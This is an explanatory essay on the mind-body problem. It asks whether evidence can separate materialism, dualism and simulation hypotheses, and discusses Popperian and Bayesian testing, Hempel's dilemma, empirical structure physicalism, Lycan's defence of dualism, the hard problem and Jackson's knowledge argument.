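# Phenomenal consciousness and the mind-body problem: can evidence separate materialism from simulation hypotheses?

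## The question and what counts as evidence

Phenomenal consciousness is what philosophers call the way an experience feels to whoever is having it. When someone bangs a shin on a table, nerves in the leg fire and the leg jerks back. An onlooker with the right instruments could record all of that, but there is also the way the pain feels to the person in pain. The mind-body problem is the question of how such feelings relate to the nerves, the brain and the rest of the physical world. The hardest part, called the hard problem, is explaining why experience accompanies brain activity at all.

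Materialism is the thesis that everything, including experience, either is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Many philosophers call it physicalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) uses the two words interchangeably. A materialist can believe in pains, banks and law courts, but holds that the physical facts fix all the facts about them. *Physicalism* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots on a grid may be symmetrical or cluttered, but two pictures cannot differ in symmetry or clutter without differing somewhere in their dots. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. A supervenes on B when A cannot differ without a difference in B. If materialism is true, a world that matched ours in every physical respect would also match it in every pain.

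Dualism is the thesis that experience, or the mind that has it, is something in addition to the physical. Some dualists believe in a non-physical mind. Others, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* calls property dualists, believe that only physical things exist but that some of them have non-physical properties, such as being in pain.

The simulation hypothesis is that we live, and have always lived, in a computer simulation. The computer running it would be in another world, which might also be a simulation. If this series of worlds ends, it ends in an unsimulated base world. The hypothesis is taken seriously today in large part because of Nick Bostrom's argument that simulated people may far outnumber unsimulated ones.

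People who discuss these theses often conflate three questions: whether the physics we know is the bottom level of reality, whether experience is physical, and whether any observation could answer either question. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), the philosopher David Chalmers separates the first two. He considers the hypothesis that a level of bits, governed by an algorithm, lies beneath quarks and electrons, perhaps with something more basic beneath the bits. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin proposed a universe roughly like this, which requires neither programmers nor non-physical minds. Another hypothesis, close to Descartes's view, is that our minds are outside physical space-time and exchange signals with our bodies. Someone could accept that and still think that quarks are the most basic level of matter. Whether observation could settle either question is a separate issue,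 because a thesis can be true even if no one can check it.

### Kinds of simulation

At the start of the film *The Matrix*, Neo lies in a pod while a computer feeds signals to his brain. Chalmers counts him as living in a simulation even though his brain is outside it, because everything he senses comes from the simulation and everything he does affects it. *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, published in Nautilus, is an excerpt from Chalmers' book *Reality+* (2022) and makes this argument. Neo's is a connected-mind simulation. In a pure simulation, the same computation runs the world and the minds of its inhabitants. Most of the people in Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) are simulated in this way and have no brain outside the simulation. One simulation can hold both kinds of inhabitant, as the Matrix does with Neo and Agent Smith, who is a program.

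The distinction matters here because only a pure simulation requires that a computation can have experiences. Neo's experiences raise no new puzzle, as he has an ordinary brain. In an interview, Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* (2022), Chalmers draws the consequence that a person who thinks consciousness has to be biological might take the fact of being conscious to rule out a pure simulation. The same fact would leave the connected kind untouched. (Chalmers himself thinks that a simulated brain would be conscious, and calls the matter open.)

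Simulations also differ in accuracy. A perfect simulation never departs from the physics it simulates in any way its inhabitants could detect. For example, a computer might track every particle throughout space and time and give each inhabitant exactly the signals that the simulated body would receive. An imperfect simulation takes shortcuts that its inhabitants could detect. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, the simulators have built only Southern California. The protagonist drives towards Nevada, ignores the road-closed signs, and sees the mountains turn into thin green lines.

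How exact a perfect simulation must be depends on how "perfect" is defined. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) grants his critic Peter Godfrey-Smith that perfect fidelity of timing would plausibly require simulating a system down to fundamental physics, and that one could doubt that a computer can simulate continuous quantities with infinite precision. A definition based on what inhabitants could detect requires less precision. If a simulated neuron fires a femtosecond late, ordinary biological noise hides the error. But inhabitants build instruments, so the simulation must also avoid errors that those instruments could detect. Chalmers remarks in the Nautilus excerpt that a rough sketch of the far side of the Moon would do until spacecraft could photograph it. Under this definition, a simulation that filled in the craters later could still be perfect, but only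 if it did so before the first camera arrived.

### What makes an observation a test

One well-known answer comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1957), who traced it in *Science* to Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the Sun would bend light from distant stars, so that stars close to the Sun would seem to have moved slightly away from it. Astronomers could test this by photographing those stars during an eclipse and again at night, then comparing the distances on the two plates. If they had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper could find no such risk in the psychology of Freud or Alfred Adler. He gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory explained both acts as responses to feelings of inferiority.

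Popper concluded that a scientific theory must rule something out, and that the more it rules out, the better it is. The bare claim that we live in a simulation does badly by this standard because it rules out nothing. The claim that we live in a simulation covering only Southern California rules out driving to Nevada, which many people have done. A believer could reply that the simulators extended the map before the drivers arrived. Popper accepted that such a rescue is always possible, but held that it lowers or destroys the theory's scientific status. The theory could still be true or worthwhile, since Popper treated whether a theory is scientific as a separate question from whether it is true. Chalmers says in the Nautilus interview that he is not currently offering the simulation hypothesis as a scientific one.

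Forbidding is a blunt instrument, however. Take the hypothesis that a certain coin lands heads 70% of the time. It forbids no sequence of tosses whatever, yet 50 heads in 100 tosses would be strong evidence against it, because a fair coin is about 6,100 times likelier to produce the sequence. The Bayesian idea of a test captures this. It compares two hypotheses by asking how probable each makes the observation, and the quotient of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. For rival hypotheses A and B and an observation E, the rule is:

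P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | B))

The left-hand side gives the posterior odds, the odds once E is known. The right-hand side has the prior odds followed by the likelihood ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the evidence affects the posterior odds only through the likelihood ratio. The prior odds depend on other considerations, such as how simple each hypothesis is and whether it offers a reasonable causal mechanism, and people often can't state these odds precisely.

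Suppose that someone thinks A is nine times as probable as B, giving A 90% and B 10%. If an observation is equally probable on both, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, however striking the observation is. If it is four times as probable on B, the ratio of A to B is 1/4 and the odds fall to 9 to 4. B's probability rises to 4/13, or about 31%, so A is still more probable. A second independent observation of the same strength would bring the odds to 9 to 16 and B's probability to 64%. Popper's refutation is the limiting case, in which the observation has zero probability on A, so observing it reduces A's probability to zero whatever the prior odds.

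Seen this way, a lack of proof matters much less than it seems to. In the Nautilus excerpt, Chalmers imagines simulators who lift the Sydney Harbour Bridge into the air and turn it upside down. He says even that would not prove that we live in a simulation, since we might live in an unsimulated world of magic whose wizards want to fool us. Still, the event would be vastly more likely if showy simulators ran our world than if it followed ordinary physics. Seeing it would therefore greatly raise the odds of such simulators relative to ordinary physics, but barely change their odds relative to wizards.

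Chalmers also argues in the other direction: nobody can prove that the world is not a simulation, because any evidence for that could itself be simulated. This shows that no observation has zero probability under the simulation hypothesis as a whole, but not that every likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 against a simulation, and the remaining 10% is split equally between perfect simulations and crude ones in which a certain experiment has an even chance of exposing a flaw. If the experiment exposes no flaw, that result was certain without a simulation and had a probability of 3/4 with one, so the odds against a simulation rise to 12 to 1 and its probability drops to about 7.7%. Only the crude versions become less probable. The perfect ones rise from 5% to 5.1%, and no number of clean results would lower their probability.

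The rule requires A and B to be incompatible, but materialism and the simulation hypothesis are not obviously incompatible. A base world might be entirely physical and contain a computer whose simulated inhabitants have experiences that are as physical as the chips. Dualism could also be true with or without a simulation. The odds therefore have to compare combinations of views, for instance materialism in an unsimulated world against materialism in a simulated one. An observation may then shift the odds between some combinations but not others.

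### Empirical equivalence and the kinds of untestability

Two hypotheses are empirically equivalent when they give every possible observation the same probability, so that the likelihood ratio is always 1. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard example, which comes from Newton. His laws yield the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. A perfect simulation of a given physics is likewise equivalent to an unsimulated world with that physics, but only if the probabilities match exactly. If simulators tended to choose laws that need little computation, then discovering that our laws need little computation would slightly favour simulation, even if the simulation made no errors.

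Equivalent hypotheses need not be equally believable, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves prior odds of 9 to 1 unchanged. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that one of two theories with the same observable consequences may have better support because it follows from a more general theory that has evidence of its own. André Kukla noted that every theory has an equivalent rival in which powerful beings manipulate our experience to make the theory look true. Kyle Stanford answers that this is only Descartes's deceiving demon, which threatens all claims to knowledge alike and so poses no special problem for science.

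This depends on what counts as an observation. Some philosophers hold that a person who sees a wooden desk has the desk itself as evidence. On this view, a simulated person, who sees at best a simulated desk, has different evidence, so even a perfect simulation would differ from an unsimulated world in what its inhabitants can observe. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, replies that whether I have the evidence of a real desk is part of what we are trying to find out. That seems right for comparing hypotheses. If we describe the evidence in terms both sides can accept, such as that there appears to be a desk, the likelihood ratio remains 1.

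The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper allowed only statements that different people can check to test a theory. A spoken report of pain meets that requirement, but the feeling itself arguably does not, since only one person has it. The Bayesian rule has no such restriction, so people can count the fact that they are conscious as evidence. Someone who rejects pure simulation because simulated brains would feel nothing is therefore relying on their own consciousness as evidence, which a Bayesian can accept but a strict follower of Popper probably cannot.

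"Untestable" can mean three things. A hypothesis is untestable now if some observation would bear on it but we lack the instruments to make that observation, as was once true of claims about craters on the far side of the Moon. It is untestable in practice if such an observation exists but nobody can be expected ever to make it. For example, anyone who flew to the distant galaxies would discover if a simulation had rendered them as a painted backdrop, but nobody will make that trip. A hypothesis is untestable in principle, relative to a given rival, if the two are empirically equivalent. The parity argument, which holds that materialism and simulation are equally untestable, is hard to assess until its defender says which sense applies to each.

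Laudan and Leplin stressed that new instruments change what people can observe, and that deriving a prediction from a theory always takes further assumptions, which also change. Evidence may therefore later distinguish theories that look equivalent today. This doesn't apply to a perfect simulation, which is by definition undetectable with any instrument its inhabitants could build. Materialism and dualism are not defined in a way that rules out such evidence, so anyone who calls the dispute between them untestable in principle has to show it by working out what each thesis implies about brains, behaviour and experience.

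## What materialism claims and how it could be tested

The supervenience claim, that a world matching ours physically would match it in everything else, must be refined before anyone can derive predictions from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Physicalism* explains why the claim is too strong. An imagined world might have all our particles, people and pains, plus some pure experience that interacts with nothing, which philosophers call epiphenomenal ectoplasm. That world would match ours physically but contain something extra. Materialists need not deny that ectoplasm is possible, only that our world contains any. The philosopher Frank Jackson therefore compared our world only with its minimal physical duplicates, which copy it in every physical respect and contain nothing else. On his definition, materialism is true if every minimal physical duplicate of our world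 duplicates everything in it, including the pains.

Jackson's definition still counts some worlds as materialist that it should probably exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world in which a certain bodily condition produces pain unless some further property blocks it. If that world happens to contain no blockers, its minimal physical duplicates contain none either, so they have the same pains and the world counts as materialist. But its physical facts alone do not guarantee pain, because a blocker could have prevented it.

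A more serious worry is that pain could supervene on the physical facts without itself being physical. The philosopher Kit Fine gave the example of the set whose only member is Socrates. Any world that contains Socrates contains the set, so the facts about the set supervene on the facts about Socrates, but a set is a different kind of thing from a person. Necessitation dualists similarly think that experience is distinct from anything physical but that the physical facts necessitate it, so they accept supervenience and reject materialism. Some materialists reply, following Hume, that distinct things cannot have necessary connections, which would make the view incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most materialists have conceded that supervenience is too weak and have looked for a stronger relation.

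A necessitation dualist can agree with a materialist about which experience goes with which physical state in every possible world, and the two views are then empirically equivalent. Other dualists think that a physical duplicate of our world could lack our pains, but that in our world basic laws of nature, called psychophysical laws, tie pains to brains. They disagree with materialists about other possible worlds, which nobody can observe. Materialism implies that two people in our world who match physically, in surroundings that match, will not differ in how their pains feel. Finding a difference would put materialism in serious trouble, but these dualists also expect no difference.

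### Three accounts of pain

To go beyond supervenience, materialists have to say what an experience such as pain is. Identity theorists hold that pain is a type of brain state. Their textbook example is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. Functionalists define pain by its causes and effects, so to be in pain is to be in a state that tissue damage typically produces and that leads to wincing, crying out and protecting the injured part. Non-reductive materialists hold that pain depends wholly on the physical without being identical to any one kind of physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit as an analogy, because the court doesn't seem to be identical with any physical object, yet nothing about it could differ unless something physical did. The positions overlap, since a functionalist who thinks that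 very different materials could play the causal role of pain is usually also a non-reductive materialist.

Suppose an alien with no C-fibres, or anything like them, injures a limb, shrieks and nurses it for a week. Anyone who thinks pain simply is C-fibre firing has to deny that the alien is in pain. A functionalist will say it is in pain if its inner state has the right causes and effects, and a non-reductive materialist can agree. Studying the alien further won't settle the disagreement, because all sides already agree about what it does and what is inside it. Doctors could refute the C-fibre claim for humans by finding patients in pain whose C-fibres were inactive, but materialists would then look for a different brain state. The choice of theory also affects whether a pure simulation could contain pain. If pain is a functional role, a computation might fill it. But if pain is C-fibre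 firing, simulated people feel none, unless a simulated C-fibre counts as a C-fibre.

A functionalist need not be a materialist, since a state of an immaterial soul could play the same causal role as a physical state. To exclude this possibility, the philosopher Andrew Melnyk uses a two-part definition, which Internet Infidels' critical *Objections to Melnyk's Case for Physicalism* (2007) reports. Something is physical if the vocabulary of fundamental physics can define it, or if it belongs to a functional kind and something physical realizes it by playing the relevant role. This definition excludes necessitation dualism, but only by requiring pain to be a functional kind, and many dualists think that a list of causes and effects leaves out the feeling of pain.

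### Hempel's dilemma

All these accounts use the word "physical", which is harder to define than it looks. The obvious course is to let physics decide, but physics changes. Carl Hempel raised this difficulty against the idea that the language of physics could serve for all of science, and Tim Crane and D. H. Mellor later turned it against materialism. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, sets it out as four premises, each attractive, that cannot all be true:

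1. Everything that exists is physical or ultimately depends on the physical.
2. To fix what "physical" means, we have to choose a theory or theories of physics.
3. Current physics is very likely incomplete, and later theories will probably include things that it neither mentions nor accounts for.
4. Future physics is unknown.

Suppose we define "physical" by current physics. The philosopher Alyssa Ney, in *Physicalism, Not Scientism*, points to several problems with that physics. Until the late 1990s, the standard theory of particles wrongly treated neutrinos as massless. Dark matter and dark energy make up an estimated 27% and 68% of the universe, and physicists have almost no idea what they are. They also have not reconciled quantum field theory with general relativity. If a better physics needs new basic ingredients, then not everything is physical in the current sense, and materialism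 under this definition is false.

Suppose instead that we define materialism by the complete physics of the future. We don't know what that physics will contain, so we can't say what materialists believe. The thesis could also become empty. Physics studies every system, so a complete physics would have to account for experience, and if matter and charge were not enough, physicists would have to add tastes and pains to the list of basic features. Dualists would have been right, yet everything would count as physical. Ney adds that physics may never be completed because people lack the money or ingenuity, which shouldn't affect whether materialism is true. David Lewis defined materialism by a somewhat improved version of today's physics, but Ney answers that this version would be almost as likely to be incomplete as today's.

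If the physical is defined by current physics, dark matter could refute materialism even if we learned nothing about minds from it. Some philosophers therefore define the physical partly by what it is not. The crudest version, on which the physical is whatever isn't mental, fails because it rules out in advance the identity theorists' view that pain is both mental and physical. Jessica Wilson's version requires only that nothing physical be mental at the fundamental level, so pain can be physical as long as its ultimate ingredients are not mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a world whose basic properties were both mental and physical seems possible, if far-fetched, and that a definition should not exclude it.

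That objection matters to anyone who wants an exact analysis of the word, but much less to someone looking for a test. Under Wilson's condition, materialism would be refuted if a complete account of the world had to list some kind of experience among its basic ingredients, beside mass and charge. Discovering new particles would not refute it. But the condition does not help us recognize such an ingredient. A physicist who found an unexplained force at work in the brain would still have to show that the force was mental.

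Another reply drops the assumption that materialism is a thesis. In *Physicalism as an empirical hypothesis*, Spurrett reports Bas van Fraassen's objection that the claim that only matter exists does not rule out any kind of theory. Van Fraassen concludes that materialists mistake an attitude of deference to science for a factual belief. Ney accepts much of this but does not share his scorn. In *Physicalism as an attitude* (2008), she treats materialism as an oath to let current physics decide what one believes in. In her later paper, someone with this attitude believes in the things that current physics describes, rejects things that scientists have good reason to think physics can never accommodate, such as Cartesian souls, and expects physics to keep improving. She compares this person to an author who stands by every sentence of a book but admits in the preface that it must contain a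 mistake somewhere.

An attitude cannot be false, so Hempel's dilemma no longer applies. But critics doubt that this attitude is what makes someone a materialist. Democritus believed only in atoms and the void, long before there was any physics to defer to. The attitude also may not be enough to make someone a materialist. Ney herself imagines physicists in the year 3000 who have had to add irreducible mental entities to their theory. People who had taken the oath to follow physics would accept those entities, and would then believe what dualists believe today.

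If materialism is an attitude, it also has no probability for observations to raise or lower, although experience might show it to be a good or bad guide. On Ney's account, a materialist who becomes convinced that the felt qualities of experiences such as pain are irreducible may deny that those qualities exist, while one who is not convinced may accept them and wait for physics to explain them. Neither has to give up the attitude.

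### Empirical structure physicalism

Gyenis keeps the last three premises of the dilemma and replaces the first with empirical structure physicalism, a claim about which situations we can tell apart using our theories, not about what exists. A theory supplies descriptions of what might happen in a region of space and time. A description fits a region if it agrees with the measurements made there as closely as the theory requires. The region's empirical content, according to that theory, is the set of all descriptions that fit it.

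Take two boxes of gas in different rooms with the same pressure, temperature and volume. Exactly the same descriptions in classical thermodynamics fit both, so that theory cannot tell the rooms apart. Statistical mechanics can, because the particles in the boxes move differently. The reverse never happens, since two boxes whose particles matched would also match in temperature. Gyenis says that thermodynamics supervenes on statistical mechanics, in a sense that compares theories and not worlds. Writing e(T, R) for the empirical content of a region R according to a theory T, theory T supervenes on theory T′ when, for every pair of regions R₁ and R₂:

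if e(T, R₁) ≠ e(T, R₂), then e(T′, R₁) ≠ e(T′, R₂)

Empirical structure physicalism holds that all the current sciences outside physics, including those of the mind, supervene in this way on current physics and on future physics. This can be true even if current physics is incomplete. Current physics need not explain dark matter or pain, as long as any two situations that differ in psychological terms also differ in its terms. Gyenis argues that new theories of physics have been able to distinguish the situations that old ones could, even when they discarded the old entities. General relativity has no Newtonian gravitational force, but it can distinguish any two planetary systems that Newton's theory can. Physicists have little reason to give up this ability, so it will probably survive the next revolution in physics too. Gyenis only sketches the historical case for this.

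In the central example, two women spend ten minutes in separate, isolated rooms. Both know everything in current physics about red, but neither has ever seen it. In each room, a loudspeaker plays a question after two minutes, a beep after five and another question after eight. The rooms match throughout by every measurement that physics allows, down to the particles in the women's brains. Could psychologists still find that only the first woman experienced red after the beep?

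According to empirical structure physicalism, two women in physically matching rooms could not give different results on a psychological test. Suppose the last question is whether each woman's knowledge of red has changed since the beep. If one says yes and the other says no, their voices move the air differently, so the rooms do not match physically. Gyenis holds that the same is true of every method psychologists have, because different results always involve some physical difference.

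The rival thesis, empirical structure dualism, is that current mental theories do not supervene on physics. Finding two rooms that psychologists can tell apart but physicists cannot would establish it. In practice, nobody can prepare two rooms that match to the last particle. The argument for the materialist thesis raises a deeper obstacle. If every psychological result is a physical event in the room, such as an answer or a brain scan, then any difference in results is also a physical difference, and no such pair can ever be found. One case that would still count is a telepath in a third room who always knows which of the two women is seeing red, although every physical measurement of their rooms comes out the same. If psychologists came to trust the telepath as an instrument, they would have found a difference that physicists had missed. The materialist thesis therefore rules out such a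 case, though few dualists expect one.

Despite its name, empirical structure physicalism is also compatible with dualism, provided that immaterial souls have effects physicists can detect. Suppose that such a soul prompts the first woman to say yes. Her voice still moves the air, so physicists can tell the rooms apart, even if they cannot explain why she spoke as she did.

It also does not settle the case in which experience makes no measurable difference. Suppose the first woman sees red after the beep and the second does not, but their brains match and they give the same answers. Gyenis accepts that this is logically possible even if empirical structure physicalism is true, but argues against it with a further principle, Occam's Contrastive Razor. According to this principle, we should have little confidence that something exists in one place and not in another if no current empirical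 theory can distinguish the two places in that respect. In Bayesian terms, the razor is advice about prior odds. It does not provide an observation that is more likely under materialism than under this kind of dualism.

Gyenis suggests in a footnote that the approach could also cover first-person experience, so that what people experience could differ only between circumstances that physics can distinguish. The proposal links experience to physics through reports that other people can obtain, but in this case the reports are the same. The women cannot tell whether their experiences differ either, because neither can compare her own with the other's. Only the proposal's claims about the measurable effects of consciousness can therefore be tested, and its conclusion about phenomenal consciousness depends on the razor.

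### Lycan's concession

If measurements cannot settle the question, materialists need good arguments, and one of them thinks that they have none. William Lycan (2009), in *Giving Dualism its Due*, writes that after forty years as a materialist he finds the arguments on both sides unsuccessful, and that his own belief goes beyond his evidence. The view he defends for the occasion is Descartes's, on which an immaterial mind interacts with the body. (In a later paper Lycan argues that this is no less plausible than the more fashionable property dualism.)

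J. J. C. Smart argued in 1959 that mental states are correlated with brain states, and that the simplest explanation is that they are the same states. Lycan replies that simplicity only decides between theories that are otherwise equally good, and that pains and thoughts do not seem at all like neural events to the person who has them. He adds that the correlations never appeared. For example, no neural feature is common to everyone who believes that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square. This example is a little unfair to Smart, who never claimed such correlations for beliefs, as Lycan admits in a footnote. Lycan also allows that there may be some correlations within a single species.

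David Lewis and D. M. Armstrong argued deductively that pain is by definition whatever state plays the causal role of pain, that neuroscientists discover that C-fibre firing plays this role, and that pain is therefore C-fibre firing. Lycan accepts the logic but disputes both premises. Against the first, he objects that an assembly of beer cans might play a role described so thinly without feeling anything, and that a dualist will say we know pain first by how it feels. The second premise assumes that only one thing plays the role, but an injury might cause both a neural event and an immaterial pain, each of which causes the wince. Lycan calls this idea silly but knows of no evidence against it. He makes the same reply to David Papineau's argument from causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. He adds that a dualist could also use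 quantum indeterminism to reject closure itself.

Lycan then answers nine objections to dualism. One is that it is unclear how a mind outside space could move a body. Lycan suggests that the mind is in space, in the head behind the eyes. Another objection comes from Paul Churchland, who argued that if the brain only supplied the mind with sensations and received its decisions, brain damage would leave reasoning and emotion mostly intact, which it does not. Lycan replies that dualists need not give the brain so small a role. An immaterial mind might rely on the brain to process sensory signals, and even to reason, much as most people rely on a calculator for difficult sums.

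Churchland's objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Suppose someone gives materialism and dualism even odds, and splits the dualist half equally between a mind that reasons without the brain and one that depends on it as Lycan describes. Learning that brain damage impairs reasoning rules out the independent mind, so materialism rises from 50% to 67% and dualism falls from 50% to 33%. Lycan is right that his version survives, and that further evidence of the same kind won't distinguish it from materialism. How far dualism falls depends on how probable the independent mind was to begin with, and Lycan would probably put that low, because Descartes already knew that the mind depended on the brain in detail.

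Other materialist replies were not written in direct answer to Lycan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two soldiers in a firing squad can each cause the same death, but it is hard to believe that such double causation is widespread. If Lycan's suggestion were right, it would happen every time someone winced. In a survey of substance dualism, Spackman (2013) still lists as a central challenge that nothing in mental life seems to require an immaterial substance. This is the argument from simplicity again, and Lycan's replies have made it stronger, because each time he adjusts dualism to fit what we know about the brain, its predictions move closer to those of materialism. If the predictions are the same, we are justified in choosing materialism because it is simpler.

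Lycan remains a materialist and hopes nobody will become a dualist because of him. He suspects that finding dualism implausible is not irrational, even though implausibility is not an argument. But he denies that the two views are equally well supported, because a dualist starts from introspection. A pain does not seem physical to the person who has it, and a materialist still has to explain why.

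## The hard problem and the arguments built on it

Lycan's dualist starts from the observation that a pain does not seem physical to the person who has it. Since the 1970s, opponents of materialism have tried to turn that impression into arguments with explicit premises, so that a materialist has to say which premise is false.

### Easy problems, the hard problem and the explanatory gap

*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) begins by separating the several things that the word "consciousness" covers. Some are abilities, such as telling stimuli apart, reporting one's mental states, directing attention and controlling behavior. Chalmers calls explaining these abilities the easy problems, although he expects the work to take a century or two. They are easy because we know what a solution would look like. Finding a mechanism that produces an ability is enough to explain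 it. Biologists explained the gene this way, by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. They did not also have to explain why DNA is a gene, because "gene" means something that does this.

The same complaint about experience is not a misunderstanding. Suppose neuroscientists find the entire mechanism by which a person picks out a ripe tomato, attends to it and says that it is red. We can still ask why she also experiences red while the mechanism runs. This is the hard problem, and Chalmers argues that theories of the brain tend to leave it unsolved. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that consciousness depends on oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cortex, which might link the colour of an object to its shape. Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has a global workspace, a kind of blackboard on which specialized processes post information for all the others.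 The first theory might explain how the brain combines information, and the second how it makes information available for report, but neither explains why anyone feels anything when this happens. Koch said in a 1992 interview that subjective feelings might have no scientific solution. In April 2026, DeBrota and List wrote in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* that there was still no accepted explanation of how consciousness fits into the physical world.

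Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, had already described the difficulty as an explanatory gap. ("Qualia" are felt qualities, such as the hurtfulness of a pain.) He compares two identities, that heat is the motion of molecules and that pain is the firing of C-fibres. People first knew heat by its effects, such as making mercury expand in a thermometer. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules produce those effects, which leaves nothing more to understand about heat. The firing of C-fibres likewise explains how an injury makes someone pull away. But it doesn't explain why pain feels the way it does, because nothing about C-fibres makes them a better match for that feeling than for another feeling, or for none.

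Levine does not conclude that materialism is false, since pain could be C-fibre firing even if we can't see why. But he thinks the gap should trouble materialists. Physicists accept the strength of gravity as a fact without explanation, but a materialist expects such brute facts only at the most basic level of physics, not in something as highly organized as a brain.

The gap also prevents us from finding out which physical state pain is. Suppose the alien without C-fibres has a hydraulic nervous system in which D-valves open whenever it is hurt. One materialist says pain is the firing of C-fibres, and another says it is either that or the opening of D-valves. Levine sees no evidence that could decide between them. If we knew which property of C-fibres makes their firing hurt, we could check whether D-valves have it too.

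### Mary and the knowledge argument

Frank Jackson at first opposed materialism, which he later defined in terms of minimal duplicates. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, looks for an argument whose premises as many people as possible would accept. He begins with Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups and sorts them into the same groups again after someone shuffles them out of his sight. Fred says he sees two colours where other people see one, and that they look as different to him as yellow and blue. Physiologists confirm that his visual system separates two bands of wavelengths within the red part of the spectrum. Jackson says we could learn every physical fact about Fred and still not know what his extra colour is like. If surgeons then found a way to give everyone Fred's visual system, people would be excited because they would at last find out.

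The better-known character is Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studied colour vision on a black-and-white television. By hypothesis she knows "everything in completed physics, chemistry, and neurophysiology", in words of Jackson's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* quotes, together with all the causal facts that follow from it. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. The argument runs:

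1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts.
2. Before she leaves, there is a fact that she does not know, namely what it is like to see red.
3. Therefore some facts are not physical facts, and materialism is false.

Few critics dispute premise 1, because it is a stipulation. They usually attack premise 2. David Lewis gave the best-known objection, which he credits to Laurence Nemirow. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, agrees that no lesson in physics or physiology will teach you what Vegemite tastes like, but he denies that what you lack is information. When you taste it, you gain the ability to recognize the taste, imagine it, and predict whether you would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis suggests that we might be rather like a machine that combines a data bank with a pattern recognizer, which makes a template of each pattern it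 is shown. The data bank may hold a complete description of a pattern that the recognizer has never been shown. When the machine is shown that pattern, it makes a template and can do something new, but it has no more information than before.

The machine shows that something could gain an ability without learning a fact, but not that this is what happens to Mary. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* makes this the main objection to Lewis. To find out whether Mary also learns a fact, we have to think about her case again, just as we did before Lewis introduced abilities. Some philosophers also argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. If they are right, Lewis can't draw the distinction he needs between gaining an ability and learning a fact. Daniel Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, thinks Lewis can answer this second objection. But in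 an interview with 3:AM Magazine, he lists the ability reply among several that he considers fatally flawed.

Daniel Dennett attacks premise 2 more bluntly by denying that a fully informed Mary would learn anything, as the encyclopedia article *Knowledge Argument* relates. In his ending to the story, Mary's captors try to trick her with a bright blue banana, but she recognizes the trick at once because she knows exactly how her brain should react to yellow and to blue. He says we find this hard to believe because we can't imagine knowing that much. Even if he is right about our imaginations, a Mary who could work out from her own reactions that she was seeing blue might still not have known beforehand what blue would look like.

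Other materialists accept both premises in a sense but deny that the conclusion follows. A reader can know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without knowing that Samuel Clemens did, although these are the same fact. These materialists say that Mary already knew the fact about red in the vocabulary of neuroscience, and that outside the room she comes to know the same fact in a new way. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019) treat this reply in *Notes to Qualia* as one application of a more general strategy, which materialists also use against the zombie argument.

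### Jackson changes his mind

Jackson eventually became a materialist. In 1982 he had held that qualia have no effect on the physical world: brain events cause both the hurtfulness of a pain and the cry of "It hurts", but the hurtfulness does not cause the cry. He compared this to a film in which Lee Marvin's fist seems to knock John Wayne's head sideways, although the projector and the film produce both images. In *Postscript on Qualia*, the claim that qualia have no physical effects became his reason for abandoning the rest of his view. He argues that we know what seeing red is like because seeing red affected us and left a trace in memory. His rough rule is that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Since he thinks the causes of Mary's new knowledge are purely physical, he concludes that what she learns should not go beyond the physical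 either. He now rejects premise 2, because someone who knew enough physics could in principle have deduced what she learns.

Jackson offers an explanation of why the premise seemed so obvious. Information about how things are related usually takes work to collect. A traveller landing in Chicago has to consult records to learn whether the weather is typical for the season, but can see at a glance that an object is round. On the theory of perception he now accepts, a sensation of red gives us complicated relational information about what is happening to us very quickly. Because we get this information at a glance, we mistake it for information about the inner nature of something. It clearly isn't about anything's inner physical nature, so we conclude that it is about something non-physical.

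Jackson's retraction depends on the causes of Mary's new belief all being physical, an empirical claim that his original argument did not need. He states it in a parenthesis: "Dualist interactionism is false." Someone who believes in a soul that acts on the brain would reject this, and neuroscientists could in principle discover who is right. But no experiment would tell us whether to adopt his rule about opinions and their causes.

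Jackson deliberately left one kind of knowledge out of the knowledge argument. Fred knows that he himself is seeing the extra colour, and nobody else can have that knowledge, however much they learn about him, physical or otherwise. Jackson thought that materialists and their opponents should both accept this, so he didn't base his argument on it. DeBrota and List think it deserves more attention. They suggest that reality may include irreducibly first-personal facts, such as the fact that I am seeing a beige screen, as opposed to the fact that Christian is seeing one. If they are right, a list of everything in the objective world would omit such facts even if it included the souls or non-physical properties that dualists believe in.

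### The zombie argument

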